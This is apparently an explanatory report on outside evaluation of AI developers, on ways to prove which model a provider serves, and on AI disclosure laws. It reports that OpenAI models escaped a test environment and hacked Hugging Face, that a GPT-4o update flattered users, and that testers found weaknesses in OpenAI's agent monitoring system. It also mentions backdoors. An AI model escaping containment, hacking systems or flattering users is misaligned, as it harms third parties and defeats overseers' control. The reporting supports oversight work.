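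OpenAI instead offered outside groups access to a model while it is still training it. This would let them find problems when they are easier to fix, and before the company's own staff start relying on the model. But the model keeps changing until training ends, so a good result halfway through may not apply to the version customers get.

### The dispute over publication

On 13 October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations. The sources said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

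Both measures would make leaks less likely but would also make the evaluations worse. An engineer who thinks a release was rushed may not say so in front of a colleague. The ban on working at two companies would leave fewer experts available, when they are already scarce, and make it harder to notice when one company skips a check its rivals consider routine. METR had information from four companies at once during its pilot.

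The companies have some reason to worry about security. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and run up charges using public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had described its precautions, including six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about unreleased models, which they refer to by codename.

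The companies' position seems to have shifted during the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to Reuters' sources, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic and OpenAI also disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. It said it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators are allowed to say so if the cuts are large.

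Anthropic's rule for new firms is understandable, because newcomers are more likely to misread a result or accidentally publish something dangerous. But it gives the company the most control over the evaluators with the least experience of arguing with it. OpenAI's rule depends on what counts as a large cut. Cutting a single number from a report could remove its most important result.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

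Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact some sensitive information.

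Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and give the public their evidence and reasoning. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets that standard more easily than Accenture. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and had begun talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

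The first review published after the announcement, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), still followed the old rules. It was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even so, knowing that the company could stop publication can influence what an evaluator writes.

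On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to METR's *Updates*, the two testers, one of them from the non-profit Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses. OpenAI let outsiders test a security system it was still using and let the public know that they had found weaknesses.

The most substantial result followed on 5 November, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's evidence included performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, surveys of employees, and interviews with about 15 of them. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Most of the 11 weeks came before the October announcement,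 so the study is not a fair test of the new terms.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

Readers can do little to narrow that range themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence, according to METR, was also open to more than one interpretation, so outside researchers with the same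 data might have reached a different figure.

| Assessment | What METR had | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of access | Could edit the text; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment section, 20 October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Research speed-up, 5 November | Internal data, about 15 interviews and the private risk report | Could redact non-public information; METR could say that it had |

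The assessment with the best access also had the most evidence removed before publication, partly because an evaluator who sees little private information has little to publish that a company would want to remove. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company is.

### When the evidence is also the secret

The overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk depends on the question being studied. Most safety results are of little use to a rival, but the best evidence of how much AI speeds up research would include details a rival would want, namely which projects went faster, what methods they used and how much compute they took.

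Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is both commercial and safety-related, since anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should not want to help every company advance faster. But it could also justify redacting almost any alarming fact about the speed of research. Readers who can't see the redacted passages can't tell whether the company removed them because they would help other developers or because they were embarrassing.

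METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. To check this, a reader would need Anthropic's compute figures, which the company considers some of its most sensitive information. Tadepalli argued that computers for experiments explained much more of the speed-up than METR thought, but had to rely on an assumed formula.

Anthropic's August risk report shows that what a company leaves out can affect how readers understand what it publishes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the version METR read, the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed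 two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but few readers would have guessed from "not yet" how close the estimate was to a doubling. A team working 1.97 times as fast finishes a year's work in six months and three days, only three days later than a team working exactly twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Only someone who had read the private version could have pointed out the difference in wording, and METR was free to publish it. This is probably the clearest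 benefit so far from giving an evaluator more access.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that evaluators should publish their evidence whenever they can, not just their verdicts. Cotra gives three reasons. First, companies learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Second, scientists outside the industry can contribute only if they can examine the evidence, and they gain less from fast development than companies' employees do. Third, published evidence lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they would not have to trust that all its judgements were right.

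Cotra also thinks that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Many are, but "Not yet by a factor of 2" was specific enough for METR to compare with the company's own figures.

Evaluators could sometimes publish more and still protect a company's secrets. They could give a year's growth in compute without the total, although rivals who can already guess the total would still learn something from the growth. They could publish a redacted passage a year later, when the methods in it are less valuable, but by then the company may have replaced the model. Or a second evaluator could read the same private evidence and say whether it agrees. This would tell the public whether METR's reading was reasonable without revealing anything new to rivals, though one more organisation would have secrets to protect. None of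 these options would settle who decides what to redact. AVERI wants an arbitrator to rule on disputed redactions, whereas in the November assessment Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information.

These arguments matter less to most people who use agents, because METR's assessments of Anthropic covered catastrophic risk and the speed of research and contain little about whether an agent reads unrelated email or picks the cheapest flight.

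### Who should pay

METR is funded by donations, and it announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million over six months. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts a large amount of free use of the companies' models. A company that disliked a report could not cut METR's budget, but it could withdraw the free use and the access, leaving METR with much less to report on.

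Evaluators have personal as well as financial ties to the companies. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said that he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. People in the field reply that it has always been small, and that former employees of these companies are well suited to judge what the models can do. Both points are fair, so evaluators should disclose such ties in each report, as METR says it does with any conflict it can't remove.

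If companies paid into a common fund and somebody else assigned the evaluators, an evaluator would lose nothing by criticising a company. Roughly this arrangement worked with pollution auditors in Gujarat, and Anthropic says it would prefer such a fund to paying Accenture directly. But the courts and the state regulator backed the Gujarat scheme. Under a voluntary fund, evaluators would still need each company's permission to enter, and a company could refuse an evaluator it expected to be strict. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but depended only on their goodwill.

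A government evaluator doesn't need a company's money and can be given legal powers that a charity can't have, but it answers to a government. The American evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An informal request that its staff report to a White House office, covered by PBS News in November, raised concerns about its independence.

The request does not show that anyone changed or suppressed a finding, and a White House has good reasons to want early news of a dangerous model. But its informality is worrying, because an informal request leaves less of a record than a formal order and staff may not feel free to refuse it. If a minister formally orders a testing centre to send its results to the president's staff, Congress and the public can object. According to Curi, the White House preferred in September to let the industry police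 itself, so an unfavourable report from CAISSI could have been unwelcome to the White House as well as to the company.

Governments can also pay for evaluations without carrying them out. The UK AI Security Institute is among METR's funders, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. An evaluator with several public and private funders can keep operating if it loses one of them, though it would still need an AI company to give it access.

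## Can a user get proof of which model is running?

METR and other evaluators test particular models. A customer who reads their reports has to assume that the product runs the same model, because the customer sees only text. Researchers call it model substitution when a company serves a different or cheaper model than the one it promised.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a provider can save money by substituting a cheaper model for the one it promised. It can replace a model of 70 billion parameters with one of 8 billion from the same family, or use a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely and so needs less memory. Some substitutions are innocent, such as those that keep a service running when the promised model is overloaded. A reseller that passes requests on to a developer can also switch models without the developer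 knowing.

| Method | What the provider must do | Extra cost | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare answers with a reference copy | Nothing | Under $1 per test | The provider treats test requests like any others |
| Signed statements from secure hardware | Run the model on special chips and publish fingerprints of the software | About 3% to 16% in one test | Nobody has extracted the chip's secret key |
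| Cryptographic proof | Publish a commitment to the weights and compute a proof for each answer a customer wants checked | Roughly 40 to 95 times the computing needed for the answer | The program that checks the proofs has no errors |

### How many requests to check

Suppose a customer had a perfect way to check which model produced an answer. If a provider sends a share s of requests to another model, n random checks will catch it with probability

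1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of catching the provider, the customer needs 29 checks if s is 10%, 299 if it is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. The total number of requests hardly matters, so a company that sends a million a day needs about as many checks as one that sends ten thousand.

The provider must not know which requests the customer will check, or it could use the promised model for those and the cheaper one for the rest. The customer also needs more checks if each check can miss a substituted answer. If a check recognises a substituted answer only one time in ten, s in the formula becomes s/10, and the customer needs 299 checks to catch a provider that substitutes 10% of requests.

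### Comparing answers with a reference copy

The simplest check is to ask the model its name. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave only their family and developer, so a user could not tell a full model from a quantised copy this way. Hidden instructions such as "You are LLaMA", which a provider can add, made the answers much less reliable.

A better test uses many ordinary answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) took 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages and asked for a continuation of each, up to 50 tokens long. They collected about ten answers per prompt from the service and as many from a reference copy of the model, then counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same token.

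Suppose two answers from the same source, whether the reference copy or the service, match at 20 positions on average, but an answer from the reference copy and one from the service match at only 17. The distance between the two sources is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If both ran the same model, the averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is large, the tester can randomly shuffle the answers' source labels a thousand times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

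In simulations, the test typically caught quantised or watermarked models 77.4% of the time with ten answers per prompt. It caught every swap between different models except some within Meta's Llama family, where it caught about three in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them. With a 5% false alarm rate, the test would flag one or two of 31 services that all ran Meta's released weights correctly, so most of the 11 probably did differ from those weights. The test does not show why, but a provider may have quantised the model to save money or set up its software wrongly. Some services were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

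Cai and colleagues showed that a provider could evade the test by using a quantised copy for only 20% of requests. The test then flagged the provider no more often than it would flag an honest one. A check that could identify the model behind every answer would need only 14 requests to catch this substitution with 95% probability. A statistical test does much worse because no single answer identifies the model, and a mixture that is 80% genuine closely resembles the original.

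Other tests of the text did no better. Software trained to recognise models by their style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but it was no more accurate than guessing when it compared a model with its own quantised copy. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly differ either. On one, Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model scored 78.2% and its quantised copy 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

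Testers get much stronger evidence if the service reports the probability the model assigned to each token. Even these probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and software, and a provider can stop releasing them. Cai and colleagues compared 11 services in March 2025, and four of them, including Anthropic's, did not report token probabilities.

For closed models, an outsider also has no reference copy. Customers can compare this month's answers with last month's, which may reveal a change but can't show whether the first month's model was the promised one. A reseller's customers, however, can use the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for three resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave detectably different answers from the official one on mathematics and science questions. It cautions that passing such a test does not certify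 that a service is faithful. For services that mix models, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates the share of requests answered by a model other than the promised one.

An agent's user can rarely run these tests, because they require sending both models the same input with the same settings, and the agent's scaffold adds hidden instructions that the user cannot copy. The company that built the agent could run the tests on the model it rents.

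### Signed statements from hardware

With attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. The best-known example is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in June 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to handle alone. It works as follows:

1. Each server contains a chip with a secret key that never leaves it.
2. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the software.
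3. The chip signs the hash, together with a key for encrypting messages to that server.
4. Apple publishes the hash of every release it uses in a public log to which it can add entries but from which it cannot remove them.
5. The user's phone checks the signature, looks for the hash in the log, and encrypts the request so that only a server with a listed release can read it. If the hash is missing, the phone does not send the request.

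Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect, and offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Apple could still release software that mishandles requests, but researchers could find it. It could not secretly send one user's requests to a server running special software.

Apple designed the system to protect users' data, not to identify a model. The same steps would identify a model if the signed hash covered its weights. The user would then know that the weights matched a published hash, without seeing the weights themselves.

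Running a model in a chip's secure mode slows it only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, with and without secure mode. Secure mode delayed the first token by 9% to 16%. It reduced total output by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial service works. To offer this proof, providers would have to use chips with a secure mode and open enough of their software for outsiders to know what a given hash stands for.

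Users must trust whoever made the chip and its key. For Private Cloud Compute, Apple designs the chip, writes the software and keeps the log. Apple said that an outside observer monitored its checks on the servers, which helps, but Apple also arranged for the observer.

The most serious weakness of attestation is that the provider has physical access to the machines. In October 2025, researchers in the United States showed that someone with such access could attach a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory, extract its secret keys and forge attestations. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, attestation on the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Attestation therefore protects well against a dishonest employee or a remote hacker, but less well against a company determined to deceive its customers, because that company can open its own servers.

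### How a proof can be cheaper to check than to produce

A customer could avoid trusting the hardware by running the model again and comparing the results, but this requires the weights. *TOPLOC* reduces the work by having the provider record small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as it runs. Another provider can then check these fingerprints with a fraction of the original computation. The checker still needs the weights, so the method suits open-weight models better than closed ones.

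Cryptographic proofs remove that requirement. They work because some calculations are much easier to check than to do. A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Multiplying A by B the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a column r of random numbers and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only 300 million. If C contains an error, the two results will almost certainly differ.

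Modern proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind for every step of a model's calculation. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the exact weights. For each answer, it also commits to the intermediate results. A hash of all these commitments then determines the random numbers for the checks, so the provider can't know them before it has committed. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider also masks what it sends, so the checker can confirm that the calculation was correct without learning anything about the weights.

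Ordinary AI services are difficult to prove things about because they round numbers as they compute, and the rounding can depend on the chip and on how many requests it is handling. Most proof systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers and always gives the same result for the same input. The proof is about that version, so the provider has to serve it to the customer.

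This changes the model slightly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model picked the same next token as the usual version at 86.3% of positions in a test text. The whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test.

The time needed to produce such proofs has fallen quickly. In February 2026 *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), citing work from 2024, described the best methods as thousands of times slower than running the model. In August a start-up called Attestable announced $20 million in funding and said it had made the proofs practical, although noze reports that the company labelled its measurements early results. Sable, which came out in November, takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer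 as to compute it. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If an agent made 50 requests of that length to book a flight, proving all of them would add $3.20.

Sable's proofs cover the whole answer, including how the model chose among likely words and when it stopped. But they are large, at about 135 MiB for a 4,096-token request, and they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now the system suits open-weight models.

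### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a proof system that keeps the weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists researchers from the company, the universities EPFL and MIT, and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with public weights and 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are used to produce each token.

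*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes two phases. The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Customers download this 6.5 MB commitment once. The provider then proves answers it has already given, usually in batches of 24, which one H100 proves at about 111 tokens per second. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only one earlier attempt had succeeded with Maverick, and that it took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens.

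A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB. The customer, an evaluator or a regulator can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without the model's weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that producing the proof takes the provider 72 to 94 times as much computing as serving the answer. Sable's figure of 41 to 50 times is not directly comparable, because Solberg measured it against different software on a different chip.

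Spot checks make the extra computing manageable. Suppose a provider answers 100,000 requests a day, each of 1,024 tokens, and a customer picks 299 of them at random after receiving the answers. If each proof takes 72 times as much computing as the answer itself, proving those 299 would add about 22% to the provider's computing for the day. The customer would download 5.6 GB of proofs and need about 85 minutes to check them. If the provider had substituted 1% of the answers, it would have a 95% chance of being caught, assuming every check were perfect.

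Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one to which the model gives the highest probability of coming next. A cheaper model would often produce the same token, so many substitutions would pass. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard. Neither setting checks that the provider chose randomly among likely tokens in the way it promised, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as complete.

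An honest provider could also fail these checks. FlashProve's whole-number version of Maverick picked a different token from the usual version at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If a provider served the usual version and its answers differed at the 6.8% rate, 29 single-token checks would have an 87% chance of producing at least one mismatch. A customer could therefore treat one failure as evidence of cheating only if the provider had promised to serve exactly the version it committed to.

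Anthropic called the release "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". The limit of 1,024 tokens, about 750 English words, is enough for a short question but far too small for an agent reading a mailbox. The team wrote a computer-checked proof in Lean that the protocol is secure, and a slow checking program, also in Lean, that gave the same result as the fast one on every test. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. Claude helped build FlashProve, and Constantin notes that the team used machine-checked proofs partly because Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

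### Extending the proof to an agent

A proof that a model produced an answer from a certain prompt is useful only to someone who knows the prompt. For example, HubSpot writes the instructions for its agent, so it could check a proof from OpenAI, but its customers could do so only if HubSpot showed them the instructions.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, addresses this problem with a design that covers hidden prompts, the results that tools return and the information an agent carries from one turn to the next. The provider commits to its hidden prompts, and the customer can check, without reading them, that the model received them.

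Song's system also lets the provider run its usual software. It spot-checks pieces of the calculation within a single answer and accepts small rounding differences. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, k checks find a faulty piece with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ, the same formula as for whole requests. At the default setting, σ is one half and the system checks 105 pieces in each of three groups. A provider that got half of a group wrong would escape detection with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if it tried 2⁶⁴ times, its chance of escaping even once would be below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

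That near-certainty applies only when a provider cheats on at least half the work. A provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 691 checks in each group and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Song has completed proofs only for small models, and one for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds.

Hardware can verify more of an agent with less overhead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a chain of signed attestations. One identifies the model, another identifies the input, and a third links both to the system prompt and the output. Another records a second model's verdict on whether the output leaks private information. Changing the model or an input would invalidate every later signature that depends on it. The chain still depends on the chip's key remaining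 secret.

### What the proof leaves open

All these methods identify a model without showing whether it is any good. If the developer had planted a backdoor, the provider could still produce valid proofs for every answer, including the ones the backdoor changed. A commitment also doesn't show how the developer trained the model. Cursor could have committed to the weights of Composer 2 without revealing that it had started from Kimi, because Cursor's own training had changed the weights.

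A commitment is more informative if someone else has examined the same weights. METR could publish the fingerprint of a model it had tested, and customers could compare it with the fingerprint in their proofs. Customers would also notice unannounced changes. If OpenAI had used such a system in April 2025, it would have needed a new commitment for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

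The proof covers the model's input and output, but not what the scaffold does with the output. A customer might have proof that the promised model recommended a $340 flight to Lisbon, even though the scaffold booked one for $390. No check of the model would have caught the bug that made Claude Code forgetful in 2026, because the right model was running and the software had deleted earlier reasoning from the conversation it was given.

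Song's system would show which tool results the model received, but it explicitly does not show whether they were true. If a booking site falsely reported that the $340 flight was full, the agent would choose the more expensive one and the proof would still be valid.

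## What must developers disclose by law, and who enforces it?

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require some developers to tell the public or officials about matters such as serious failures and tests for dangerous abilities. A cryptographic proof can't reveal these, though it can show which model answered a customer. The two state laws mainly concern catastrophes, and the EU law applies more to models than to the products built on them, so the disclosures don't show users how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight.

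### Three laws compared

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Companies covered | Those that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Nearly the same | Any that offer a general-purpose model in the EU; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
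| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Nearly the same | A summary of the training data |
| What officials get | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Technical documents on request; for the largest models, incident reports too |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Nearly the same | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential |
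| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new oversight office | The European Commission, through its AI Office |

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties under the California law. A developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report before offering a new model to others, send its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the developer must follow it. The report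 on each model must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer may report that it used none.

SB 53 is stricter about redactions than METR's pilot, which allowed some unmarked redactions. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

New York originally planned a tougher law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. But New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, adds that the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

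SB 53 may not require reports on most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, because Anthropic says they fall below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The company publishes system cards for its models anyway.

The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, at 10²⁵ operations. A developer whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers of smaller general-purpose models must still keep technical documents, which include the training compute, and show them to the AI Office if it asks. The public summary of training data must name the top 10% of websites, ranked by how much content the developer took from them.

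A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with these rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety chapter, companies send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their largest models. They publish summaries only where publication helps to assess or reduce risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

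### Audits and agents built on rented models

Illinois requires an outside audit, but California and New York do not. The EU's code comes closer than those two states, because its signatories agree to have independent evaluators test each of their largest models, unless the model is as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. These tests cover the model but don't check whether the company does what it tells its customers.

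Besides asking for documents, the EU's AI Office has been able since August 2026 to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. If the office uses these powers, it could provide the independent verification that developers have otherwise offered only on terms they negotiated.

Most agent builders are not covered by these rules. HubSpot did not train the model inside its Breeze agent, so neither state law requires it to publish anything about Breeze. In the EU, OpenAI must give companies like HubSpot documents on its model's capabilities and limits, but HubSpot does not have to pass them on to its customers. The Act's separate duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, did not yet apply in December 2026.

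A builder can become a model provider in the EU by retraining someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor says it used about three times as much compute to train Composer 2 as was used to train the base model, Kimi. Cursor would therefore count as a provider of Composer 2 in the EU and would have to document its changes.

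### Enforcement so far

No developer appears to have paid a penalty under any of these laws by early December 2026. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months.

In California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February of releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model had both strong hacking ability and the ability to work alone for long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows a weakness in any law that makes a company follow its own rules. Precise rules are easier to break, so the company has a reason to write vague ones.

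Private lawsuits may test SB 53 before the attorney general does. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that a class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse the hack by saying the models acted on their own.

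### Federal rules and the White House accord

Congress has not passed a comparable law, and several attempts to override the states' laws have failed. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that a December 2025 White House order aims to weaken state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may make states reluctant to enforce them.

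In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials had not published federal rules for the most advanced models. Without access to the rules, small companies cannot follow them and customers cannot check whether large companies do.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the commitment sets out voluntary steps. Each company will run "robust internal controls" and hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board will review the internal and external auditors' reports. Duball adds that the controls should monitor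 what models can do and give staff enough authority to stop the models from hacking into other systems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. The auditors report to the company's own directors, so customers may never see what they find. The companies had already promised or taken some of the steps in the accord. Still, directors who have received a bad audit cannot later say they did not know about the problems it found, which could matter in a lawsuit. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

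### Punishing false statements

American law can also punish a developer for what it chooses to say. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. The developer must have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. If a developer advertised that its agent finds the cheapest fare 95% of the time, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could ask for the tests behind that figure. The FTC could do little about a boast like "the smartest travel agent", which is too vague to be proved true or false.

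The FTC used this approach against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and employed no lawyers to check the quality of its legal work. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. The final 2025 order required it to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and bars it from claiming that its service matches a human professional unless it has evidence. The FTC had to show only that the company lacked evidence for its claims, not how the product worked.

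Securities law protects investors in a similar way. In 2024 the investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 to settle charges that it had claimed to use clients' data in AI-driven investing when it could not. The charges against the founder of the shopping app Nate are similar. These laws will cover more of what Anthropic says if it sells shares to the public. In the prospectus for the planned offering, quoted by Duball, Anthropic already warns investors that autonomous abilities "could increase the potential for harm".

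Both routes mostly leave developers free to say nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, though they can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A developer that publishes a poor test result may therefore face more legal risk than one that publishes nothing. Mandatory disclosure reduces this advantage of silence. SB 53 bars false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, New York's attorney general will also be able to sue over false statements, but private citizens will not.

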